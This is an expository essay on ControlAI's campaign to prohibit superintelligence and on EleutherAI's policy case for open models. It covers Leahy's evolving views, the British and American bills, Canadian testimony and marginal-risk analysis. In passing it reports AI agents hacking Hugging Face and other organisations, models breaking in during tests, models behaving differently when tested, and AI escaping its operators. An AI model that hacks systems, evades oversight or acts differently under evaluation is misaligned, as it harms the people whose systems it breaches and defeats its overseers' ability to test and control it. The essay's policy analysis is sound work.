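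One of the authors replied that they had planned a section on how such actions added up to preventing extinction, but had cut it at the last minute because they couldn't explain it well enough in time. The author acknowledged that talking to friends would obviously not produce a global agreement, but said any good plan would need far more people to know about the danger, so they had started there. Their priorities had changed considerably since 2022, and they now thought that public ignorance, more than missing technical ideas, was holding back efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

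Researchers at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the effects of automated systems, objected to the whole framing in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). They took long-term risks seriously but thought extreme positions about superintelligence weakened AI governance, and they wanted to concentrate on holding people responsible for AI systems. Governments could pass both accountability laws and a ban, but politicians have limited time, and a campaign for one may leave less time for the other.

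A lasting ban would also have to cope with falling training costs. *The Compendium* used the cost of reproducing GPT-2 as an example, and a reader corrected its figures. The full model had cost an estimated $43,000 to train, and by late 2024 anyone could reproduce it for about $250. If the first figure dates from GPT-2's release in 2019, the cost fell about 170-fold in five years, or a little less than threefold a year. Another reader replied that frontier models were becoming more expensive, and that the first model to reach a new level of ability was the most dangerous. So governments might begin by watching a few very large projects, but they would have to watch more and smaller ones each year.

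### The end of Conjecture

In March 2026, Leahy announced Conjecture's closure and his move to ControlAI in *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, published on his website. Conjecture had proposed CoEm as an alternative to large general models, but the leading companies kept building them.

*The Compendium* makes Leahy's move into politics easy to understand. If alignment may take decades and the companies won't wait, a small laboratory can do good research and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. Another year of his work would then do more good in politics, where it might help gain researchers the time they need. This gives him a reason to campaign, but it doesn't prove that Conjecture closed for that reason. A start-up that depends on investors may also run out of money or customers.

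He still argues for a ban on superintelligence on the grounds that people don't understand it. When he appeared on the Modern CTO Podcast as US Director of ControlAI, the show introduced the episode by suggesting that the safest course might be to ban superintelligence outright "rather than pretend we already understand it".

### What Leahy came to think of EleutherAI

Leahy has defended EleutherAI's early releases as reasonable for their time, and Conjecture's leaders still defended them in their 2023 reply to the company's critics. They also mentioned mistakes that Leahy had publicly admitted. But he has criticised people who want to release every model more sharply than he has criticised his own group's decisions.

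Leahy can blame the companies for the race without condemning EleutherAI. *The Compendium* describes the people driving the race as well-funded and motivated by ideology, and the volunteers who copied GPT-3 on borrowed hardware were not well-funded. They did help others scale up, though. EleutherAI claimed in 2021 that the GPT-3 paper had done nearly all the damage, which made sense if other developers had mainly lacked an insight. But if resources limit progress, as Leahy wrote in 2024, giving away an enormous dataset and trained models looks more significant than EleutherAI admitted. This is a modest charge, because EleutherAI never gave away computing power, the scarcest resource. Even so, Leahy's later view somewhat weakens his early defence of the releases.

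### Which of his beliefs changed

| Subject | What Leahy believed at EleutherAI | What he believed from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | GPT-3 was strong evidence that current methods might be enough | Progress depends on resources more than on new insights |
| Arrival of AGI | Probably soon | Still soon, with superintelligence following quickly |
| AI companies | They used safety to justify keeping control of their models | They weaken regulation and have co-opted safety work |
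| Alignment research | More people should get large models to study | Research is far from a solution and may need decades |
| Stopping AI development | Infeasible | Possible through global governance |

He still distrusted companies, but where at EleutherAI he had wanted to give outsiders the same kind of model that the companies had, he now wanted to stop the companies from building the most powerful ones. In both cases he opposed letting a few firms control such systems.

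Conjecture's leaders changed their minds most about what governments can do. Leahy had contributed to the part of the 2022 paper on GPT-NeoX-20B that treated halting capabilities research as infeasible. In *The Compendium* (2024), he and his co-authors admitted that they were far from achieving global governance of AI but said they "believe it to be possible". Without that belief, the rest of the document would support despair or more research as much as prohibition.

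Governments had since started to pay attention to AI. One reader disagreed with *The Compendium* that they weren't taking it seriously, citing a US national security memorandum on AI. He said he would have agreed before ChatGPT made language models famous in late 2022. But a government that sees AI as a national security issue may decide to try to win the race instead of ending it.

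## Campaigns to prohibit superintelligence

Leahy and his colleagues first asked for a pause in AI development and later for a prohibition of superintelligence. A pause stops some kind of development for a fixed time or until a particular event. A prohibition makes developing superintelligence illegal until certain conditions are met, which may never happen.

The best-known version of those conditions comes from an October 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March 2023 pause letter. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the signatories wanted the prohibition to last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald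 Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, also signed, but he saw the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures and wrote that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

Licensing also requires safety measures, but it lets a regulator approve each new model once the developer shows that it meets the rules. Campaigners for a prohibition don't think any developer could honestly pass such a test for superintelligence. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* made this case in June 2026, after the US government had set up voluntary reviews of new models. It argued that such reviews treat AI as a dangerous weapon in human hands, whereas superintelligent systems would pursue their own goals.

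In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development, which would slow it down but still allow them to build superintelligence. Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". This is too strong, because if alignment research needs more time than the companies are leaving it, every year of slower development reduces the shortfall. But a company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again, and Miotti wanted to take that decision away from it.

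### From a pause to a plan, 2023–2024

The March 2023 letter relied on the companies' cooperation, and they didn't stop. The extinction statement that Leahy signed in May was even weaker, naming a priority without proposing any measure. The heads of AI companies could therefore sign it easily, and their signatures later became some of ControlAI's best evidence. Legislators may suspect campaigners of exaggerating, but will probably take more notice when a chief executive says the same thing about his own industry. Sceptics reply that such warnings also advertise the products' power.

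ControlAI took the demand for a pause to governments that autumn, around the AI Safety Summit in Britain. The countries attending acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they did not agree on any limits to its development.

ControlAI then campaigned against deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings of people. It wanted the law to apply to the companies that supply the technology as well as the people who misuse it. Leahy regarded this as a first step. Deepfakes had already harmed people, so legislators could act without accepting a prediction about superintelligence, and a law that made developers responsible for one kind of harm would be easier to extend to others. He and Alfour took the same view of responsibility in 2025, when a Canadian MP asked them about deepfakes and cyberattacks. One of them answered that liability should fall on whoever is best placed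 to prevent the harm, usually the company with the technical staff rather than the user.

*A Narrow Path* (2024) was far more ambitious. It set out a plan for policymakers in three phases:

- **Phase 0, Safety.** Countries immediately pass laws and create institutions to prevent the development of AI that people can't control. The aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.
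- **Phase 1, Stability.** Countries build an international system of oversight that can survive rivalry between governments and attempts by states or private groups to break the rules.
- **Phase 2, Flourishing.** With uncontrolled superintelligence prevented, people work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

The plan's first phase imposes prohibitions, the second mostly builds institutions to maintain them, and the third gives them a purpose beyond delay. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti explained the plan and discussed the need for a science of intelligence. He also argued against AI that improves itself and talked about "unbounded" AI, the opposite of the boundable systems that Conjecture was trying to build. The plan thus made Conjecture's research aim a matter for governments.

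According to its summary, the plan would bring 20 years of safety and a lasting system of oversight only "with correct execution", which is the difficult part. Countries would also have to act domestically before the international system exists, and ControlAI has had to defend that order ever since.

### How ControlAI recruits supporters

Since November 2024, ControlAI has focused on meeting legislators individually to tell them about the risk of extinction. Its staff usually contact legislators without an introduction, offer a briefing and ask them to sign a public statement. ControlAI also briefs journalists, helps online video creators cover superintelligence, and gives the public tools for writing to their representatives.

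On 1 June 2026, ControlAI reported that it had briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. By 21 August, it put the number above 400 and claimed the support of more than 125 British lawmakers and more than 30 Canadian ones. One Canadian signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois's MPs, so the Canadian figure probably includes many people who didn't sign individually.

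*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted 125 British signatories by 5 May 2026, from at least 160 meetings. That is almost four signatures for every five meetings, which is high even if people who agree to meet are more interested than most. Of the signatories, 93 sat in the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures, which have no power over national security.

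Mass emails contributed much less. ControlAI tells visitors to its website that lawmakers support it partly because they "have received thousands of messages from people like you". It had a mailing list of over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and the British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimated that these emails alone had produced five to ten supporters, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 messages. The emails may have helped in other ways, such as by making lawmakers more willing to accept a briefing.

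The statement that the British signatories signed, reproduced in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Someone who wanted only a licensing system could sign it, so signing it didn't amount to endorsing a ban. ControlAI's Canadian *Campaign Statement* goes further and asks Canada to negotiate an international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI".

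In December 2025, one supporter, the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith, also went further and called for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence "until we know what we are dealing with and how to contain it", as CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported. The government replied that existing rules already regulated AI.

On 8 January 2026, a peer told the House of Lords that the government should recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Leahy had made the same three requests to Canadian MPs about five weeks earlier. ControlAI was evidently getting its proposals into parliamentary speeches, sometimes almost unchanged.

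### Leahy's evidence to the Canadian Parliament

Leahy and Alfour appeared before the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons on 1 December 2025 as the heads of Conjecture. Alfour told the committee he had "helped found" ControlAI, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. Miotti may therefore have had more help starting the group than ControlAI's own pages suggest.

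Leahy began with 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a nuclear arms treaty and countries adopted the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He used these examples to show that rivals can cooperate against a common danger. This is a fair reply to the claim that such agreements are impossible, but the ozone treaty required a smaller sacrifice than a ban on superintelligence would. Manufacturers could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, and no country expected those chemicals to give it a military advantage.

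He then gave a short version of the argument for expecting catastrophe from superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive had said that people understood perhaps 3% of how current AI systems work, and Leahy thought even this was too high. He made three recommendations:

1. Canada should publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause human extinction.
2. Canada should begin negotiating an international agreement to prohibit it, and to monitor and restrict its precursors, such as AI that improves itself.
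3. Canada should prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil.

Alfour said that some precursors to superintelligence also have other uses. Data centres are useful to the economy but also necessary for building superintelligence, and an AI system that is good at hacking may help an army or escape from its operators. He thought countries should regulate these precursors by international agreement, because no country should be held back by restrictions "while others forge ahead". He treated precursors useful only for AI research, such as systems that improve AI without human oversight, as a separate category. The chair stopped him when his five minutes ran out, before he could explain what Canada could do about dangerous AI by itself.

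Linda Lapointe, a Liberal MP, asked about Canada's new AI safety institute. Alfour said that testing was important, but that the tests had already produced worrying results and it was time to act on them. When another member asked what the institute should do, one of the witnesses said that it could only observe, and that somebody needed the authority to impose limits.

The Bloc Québécois MP Luc Thériault raised a more modest proposal from MIRI, the research organisation whose staff had once helped persuade Leahy not to release his GPT-2. A week earlier, MIRI's chief executive had told the committee that a worldwide shutdown was not yet politically feasible. He wanted governments to first build an "off-switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work later. In the official transcript, House of Commons of Canada's *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2025), one of the Conjecture witnesses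 welcomed the idea but warned against waiting for a superintelligent system to appear, because people probably wouldn't recognise the first one until it was too late. The two plans are compatible, since a government needs much the same powers to stop AI development now as to stop it later in an emergency.

Several members seemed persuaded of the danger, but the Canadian government had other priorities. Its AI minister had said that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Leahy gave evidence again on 15 April 2026, this time to a Canadian Senate committee and as ControlAI's US Director. He introduced himself as a former head of EleutherAI and Conjecture. Canada still had no bill of its own in September, when Miotti described a British bill as the first in the world.

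### The British bill

ControlAI wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from parliamentary lawyers and gave the draft to the Prime Minister's office. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the British House of Commons on 8 September 2026.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from May, would make it a crime to develop superintelligence deliberately or to recklessly ignore the risk of doing so. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would normally have to order the destruction of the model's weights. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code, such as an AI company's own scaling policy, would be a defence.

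Most of the draft concerns the precursors that Leahy and Alfour had talked about in Canada. It has different rules for each kind:

| Precursor | Examples in the draft | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power | Large suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what purpose |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers take precautions against making their AI materially better at them |
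| Accelerants | AI that carries out AI research with little human direction | Nobody may work on it deliberately |

Under these rules, a company could still use AI in its research if a person specified or approved the goals and methods before each important stage. But a company that set out to let AI systems direct the research would commit an offence with the same maximum penalty as building superintelligence.

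ControlAI calls this bill "surgical", and it does leave most uses of AI alone, but it would also restrict companies that had no intention of building superintelligence. Under the draft, deliberately making an AI system much better at hacking autonomously counts as helping to develop superintelligence. A security company that trained such a system to test its clients' defences might be committing a serious crime. ControlAI set the threshold this early because a law that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late, but as a result the prohibition covers systems that companies can already build.

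The government refused to support the bill. It was a private member's bill, which is one introduced by an individual legislator. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* pointed out that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. Sobel's bill mainly served to put pressure on ministers. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was still considering narrower measures against threats to national security.

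### The American bills

ControlAI has also shared a draft bill with Democratic and Republican offices in the US Congress. Miotti said it would prohibit superintelligence but leave companies free to develop other AI for defence and the economy.

Broader legislation reached Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a pause, a regulator and a ban. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, warned against treating these as one proposal. The pause would cover any advanced AI trained with more than a set amount of computation, and would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had issued its safety rules. The ban on superintelligence would stay until Congress repealed it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison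 for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The conservative site RedState claimed that ControlAI had drafted this bill in London. But the reporting quoted in RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) says only that ControlAI wrote the British bill and "consulted on the U.S. one". RedState also objected to one of ControlAI's backers, Jaan Tallinn, because he had led an early investment round in Anthropic. His investment is a reason to ask whether ControlAI treats Anthropic more gently than its rivals. But it seems unlikely that ControlAI is protecting that investment, since it wants to forbid Anthropic's most ambitious work.

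Both American bills went to committee, and neither has become law. Their prospects improved somewhat in November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters in the House, said a pause, regulation and a ban should top the party's agenda "on day 1". Supporters will have to reintroduce the legislation because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

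They also face a president who opposes such rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports new Democratic majorities of 259 to 173 in the House, with some seats undecided, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a ban would need many Republican votes. It therefore makes sense that ControlAI approached both parties, even though Sanders presented his bill as a fight against "AI oligarchs".

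The election result doesn't show that Americans voted for a ban. Lau and colleagues cited an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the local ballot measures that Landes described were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, and a voter who opposes a nearby data centre for those reasons may have no opinion on superintelligence.

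### What the incidents of summer 2026 changed

ControlAI already had most of its British supporters and its draft bill when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The Effective Altruism Forum assessment counted 125 signatories in early May. Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 125" on 30 July, as did ControlAI three weeks later. That figure may include a few new names, and Parliament was in recess for part of the time, but the incident didn't lead to a large increase in signatures.

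It gave existing supporters a reason to do more. Sobel called it "an early warning shot" and asked the government to raise superintelligence when Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Anthropic then revealed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and in September one of its engineers, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. ControlAI had a bill ready when politicians were looking for something to do.

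On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, asking him to support Sobel's bill and seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the longer list of signatories to ControlAI's statement, because its signatories explicitly asked for a ban.

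The incidents also helped people who wanted milder measures. In July, US lawmakers from both parties backed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, according to the Turkish news site Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. British lawmakers tried to add a similar power to a cyber security bill, with Sobel and ControlAI's support. The government rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

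Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, another ControlAI supporter, secured the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, scheduled for 19 November. He planned to cite the hacking of companies and government systems, and to ask for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence" and binding rules for the most powerful systems. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that AI agents had already breached government systems in Australia and the United States.

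Around the end of November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda and seek a "Manchester Compact" on safety. A year earlier, his predecessor's government had replied to ControlAI that existing rules already regulated AI.

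But Burnham didn't call for a prohibition. He wanted developers to be open about risks, independent experts to check their work, and people to be able to step in when a system went wrong. Someone who thinks nobody can control superintelligence would conclude from Burnham's principle that nobody should build it. Burnham evidently hopes better oversight will allow development to continue safely.

### Whether a ban would work

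RedState asked who would enforce a worldwide ban, since the US Senate has no authority over other countries. The American bill would instead tell the US government to seek agreements with other countries. Each country would have to enforce its own law and would need a way to tell whether the others were cheating.

Leahy and Alfour admitted in Canada that checking compliance would be difficult. Nuclear inspectors are helped by the bulk of uranium ore and the difficulty of hiding centrifuges. Inspectors could look for data centres in a similar way, because they are large and need special equipment. But a finished AI model is a computer file, and one of the two witnesses said that governments had never been very successful at controlling software exports. Leahy and Alfour therefore wanted to stop development before the file existed.

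The British draft would require large suppliers of computing power to report regularly on who was using it, which would give inspectors some information. Suppliers would only have to record what they knew of a customer's purpose, however, and a customer secretly breaking the law would lie. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested making companies publish information about their training runs in a public database, according to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*. Rivals and independent researchers could then look for suspicious projects. But neither system would easily reveal a new training method that let a small group do what now takes a huge project.

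Canadian MPs were more worried about falling behind. One asked whether Canada would be left watching its adversaries win if it stopped and China or Russia didn't. Alfour had already said that stopping wouldn't hurt Canada, because no country could control a superintelligence and whoever built one would endanger itself. Miotti says much the same about China, and wants the United States to combine a domestic ban with bilateral agreements and deterrence of other countries.

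Their answer depends on what governments believe. Suppose a government thinks it has a probability *q* of controlling the superintelligence it builds, and would gain *V* if it succeeded and lose *L* if it failed. If nobody else is going to build one, it should go ahead only if *qV* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, that is, if *q* is greater than *L* / (*V* + *L*). If failure would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, the government should be more than 99% sure of keeping control before it builds. This supports ControlAI, because hardly anyone claims to be that confident.

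A government that shares ControlAI's fear may still join the race if it expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway. It then faces a disaster whether or not it takes part, and may prefer even a 10% chance of controlling the system itself to leaving control to an enemy. So ControlAI needs governments to trust that others will stop, as well as to accept that superintelligence is dangerous.

The objection about rivals is also stronger against banning precursors than against banning superintelligence itself. One witness in Canada agreed that countries can gain a lot from stronger AI as long as they can still steer it. Alfour therefore wanted international agreements on AI skills such as hacking. Yet the British draft would restrict those skills at home without waiting for a treaty, and its prohibitions would bind the government too. ControlAI could argue that somebody has to go first, but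 Britain would be accepting the kind of one-sided disadvantage that Alfour had told Canadians no country should bear.

Lawmakers also have to decide what exactly they are banning. ControlAI and its allies have used several definitions:

| Where it appears | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Leahy's evidence in Canada | AI that is more competent than all humans at all relevant tasks and can act beyond human control |
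| ControlAI's text on the British "kill switch" | AI that can compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and upend international stability |
| ControlAI's draft British bill | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get round the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police |
| The Sanders and Casar bill | AI that surpasses humans in most fields, or that can destroy or disempower humanity |

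Leahy's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to escape control, so it excludes a system that is smarter than everyone but reliably obedient. This makes the ban easier to accept but doesn't resolve the main disagreement. Many AI developers would agree that nobody should build an uncontrollable superintelligence, but they think they can build one that stays under control.

The British draft uses a test based on what a system could do to the state, which avoids the need to measure intelligence. This is sensible for a security law, but a court might have trouble applying it. An AI far less able than a human scientist might still evade the police and seriously damage a power grid, and nobody can safely test whether a system could overpower an army.

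ControlAI's answer is to rely on the precursors, which people can observe earlier. A court could hear evidence that a company had made its AI much better at hacking without deciding whether the result was superintelligent. The draft would presume a substantial risk in such a case. But the list can't stay fixed. One of the witnesses in Canada said that superintelligence gets easier to build over time, so more things count as precursors. He already listed publishing open models among the things governments should limit.

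## EleutherAI's policy case for open models since 2023

EleutherAI's mission statement treats the danger of AI as a reason for openness. It calls interpretability and alignment research "of utmost importance for AI governance" but doesn't say what governments should do. Since 2023, EleutherAI has mostly asked governments not to burden small open developers with rules written for large companies, and to pay for computers that such developers can't afford.

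### The EU AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The position added duties for developers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Parliament wanted to exempt open-source AI components from the Act unless someone supplied them commercially, but it appeared to exclude foundation models from this exemption, which would have given a volunteer group the same duties as OpenAI.

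EleutherAI responded in July with a position paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, written with Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future. The six organisations wrote that openness alone could not ensure good outcomes, and accepted that all foundation models in service or on the market, including open ones, should meet baseline requirements for transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment. They proposed heavier duties only for models that were commercially deployed or exceeded a threshold, which a new European AI Office would set and periodically review.

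They thought several of Parliament's duties were impractical for open projects:

| Proposed duty | Objection |
|---|---|
| Run a quality management system | This requires a definite final product and staff who know the law |
| Involve independent experts in assessing risks | Hiring auditors is expensive, and outsiders can already inspect an open model |
| Record the energy used in training | Only the owner of the computers can measure it accurately |
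| Keep documentation for ten years | A volunteer project may have no legal entity to keep it |

In its own blog post, EleutherAI used Pythia as an example, saying that each of the suite's more than 5,000 variants and saved checkpoints would count as a separate model and need its own documentation, testing and reporting. The 16 main models have 154 checkpoints each, or 2,464 in total, so the figure must include many other variants. A regulator might have accepted one set of documents for the whole suite, but EleutherAI could not be sure of that.

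The six organisations also wanted the Act to define "AI component" and to make clear that people could develop open components together and post them in a public repository without coming under its rules. They asked the AI Office to work with open-source developers, and wanted the research exception to allow limited testing in real conditions, such as public demonstrations.

The final Act of 2024 included much of this. It exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. EleutherAI's own models are far below that threshold. These rules resemble the two levels of duty that the six had requested, but larger companies had also lobbied for lighter rules, so it is hard to say how much the paper influenced the Act.

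They had less success with the research exception, which still doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argues that researchers can be subject to the Act's obligations despite the exception.

EleutherAI promised to comply with the final law as well as it could and to publish every cost of doing so. These figures would be valuable evidence, because both sides in such debates usually guess at the burden on small developers. In May 2026, the policy section of EleutherAI's blog listed only two posts, and neither reported these costs.

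### Public computers and private models

In autumn 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held AI Insight Forums to help senators prepare legislation. In a written statement, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman asked for more AI research funding through the Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's largest supercomputers. She also asked senators to fund the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a planned public pool of computing power and data for researchers.

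She said that EleutherAI, LAION and the Canadian institute Mila held the only major grant for advancing AI on the government's largest supercomputer. No American academic institution had trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, except by contributing to other groups' projects, while five in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. A model's size is a crude measure of its quality but a reasonable indication of who has access to large computers.

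Biderman's best example of the harm done by secrecy was Minerva, a Google model for mathematics from June 2022. Mathematicians couldn't use it, so it had hardly been applied. Google then worked with several academics on Baldur, a model for formal proofs built on Minerva, and the academics lost access to it when the project ended. EleutherAI had to reproduce Minerva to give mathematicians something similar. She regarded this as repairing a loss to science, but someone who wants AI to advance more slowly would see it as another group making models better at reasoning.

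Biderman called AI safety "a real and pressing issue" but argued that closed models are not safe. She said companies' safety filters mostly make the models look safe, and that users could easily get round them. She also criticised software meant to recognise machine-written text, and wanted regulators and researchers to test it.

She described problems that people could already observe, such as biased output, copied training text and safety products that don't work. She did not mention extinction or loss of control, although the 2022 GPT-NeoX-20B paper, which she co-wrote, had discussed the risk of extinction. Her statement shows that she thought she could make the case for openness without raising the more speculative dangers, but a short statement about research funding can't reveal everything she believes about AI risk.

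She most wanted senators to remember the need for clear law on copyright and AI training. She said that every month she spoke with another organisation that wanted to be more open but feared the legal consequences. EleutherAI had a direct interest in the issue because it had published the Pile. It has since built the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text.

The National Science Foundation opened a pilot of NAIRR in January 2024. President Biden had ordered the pilot in his October 2023 executive order on AI, so it is hard to credit EleutherAI with it.

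### A dispute over transparency

EleutherAI wants openness so that outsiders can check developers' claims, and it has opposed measures of transparency that don't help outsiders do this. In October 2023, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published an index that scored ten developers on 100 indicators of transparency. The average score was 37.

Later that month, EleutherAI published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges et al., 2023), which Biderman co-wrote, on its blog. It argued that the index mainly measured how well companies documented commercial products. By the critique's count, releasing the weights and training data was worth only 3 of the 100 points. GPT-4 scored 48 on the index, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model.

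They thought companies could raise their scores by hiring people to write documents, without telling researchers anything useful. Small groups could not afford to do this, so an index meant to hold companies accountable would help the largest ones. EleutherAI made the same complaint about the AI Act.

The critics had a stake in the result because they, or their institutions, had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model they thought deserved 85 points. They also acknowledged that open models scored higher than closed ones despite the index's alleged bias.

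BLOOM-Z had lost points because its developers hadn't reported how many people it affected or how its applications were divided among industries. Lambert and colleagues replied that nobody could know this about a model that people download and run themselves. They were right that the question was unfair to BLOOM-Z's developers, but opponents of open weights cite the same fact as a reason not to release powerful models.

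Stanford's researchers repeated the assessment six months later. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covered 14 developers and kept the same 100 indicators despite the critique.

### Marginal risk

Biderman and her EleutherAI colleague Aviya Skowron soon worked with some of the same Stanford researchers on a paper about open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to assess the **marginal risk** of a release, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or other technology, such as web search.

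Biderman probably had a limited part in the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. It has 25 authors, and she and Skowron are both in an alphabetical group of 15 in the middle of the list. Five others wrote the post summarizing it. The paper is therefore good evidence of a position she was willing to endorse, but not of her own wording or emphasis.

The marginal risk of a release is (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *H*, where *P*₀ is the chance of some harm without the release, *P*₁ is the chance with it, and *H* is the size of the harm. Suppose the chance of a certain cyberattack in a given year is 20% without an open model and 21% with it. Even if attackers use the model in every successful attack, it has added only one percentage point to the chance of an attack. Evidence that a model can help with an attack therefore doesn't show that releasing it makes an attack much more likely.

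*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the method in six steps. For an open model that can find flaws in software, they would involve questions like these:

1. **Specify the threat.** Who would use the model to attack whom, and how?
2. **Assess the existing risk.** How often do attackers already find such flaws with other tools?
3. **Assess the existing defences.** How quickly do software companies repair them?
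4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Does the model find flaws that attackers would otherwise have missed?
5. **Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against.** Can companies use the same model to find and repair the flaws first?
6. **State the uncertainty and assumptions.** Would the answer change if users trained the model further?

Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk was low in some cases, but that research was insufficient to characterise it for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also thought people disagreed partly because different studies covered different steps. One researcher might show that a model gives dangerous instructions and another that the instructions are already online, but neither measures how much the model increases the risk.

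Supporters of openness argue that governments should demand evidence of marginal risk before restricting open models. EleutherAI made a similar argument in 2021, when it said that the worst actors didn't need its help. The newer method is more demanding because it requires a separate answer for each threat. But a lack of evidence doesn't show that the risk is low, and someone who thinks the possible harm is enormous may want the developer to prove that a model is safe instead.

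Small increases can also add up. If 20 releases each raise the risk by 5% over its previous level, the risk becomes 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times as high, even though each increase looked minor. Assessors can detect this by also comparing the risk with its level on a fixed earlier date, but then they have to decide which releases were responsible for the increase.

The choice of comparison also matters because an open model may be riskier than a closed one with exactly the same abilities. The closed model's developer can watch for misuse and block users. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and accessible. But it reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available, and that a comparison at release can't show for certain what will happen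 later, because users may train the model further and weaken its protections. Some frontier models also recognise tests and behave differently in them, so developers may underestimate the danger before release.

### The American consultations

In February 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises EleutherAI's reply. EleutherAI thought that restricting open weights would sacrifice a great deal for comparatively little benefit. It argued that when a model is open, the people closest to its use can adjust its abilities and limits, study its internal behaviour while it runs, and check its training data for signs that it is unsafe for their purpose. It added that hospitals and government offices can run an open model without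 sending private information to an outside company.

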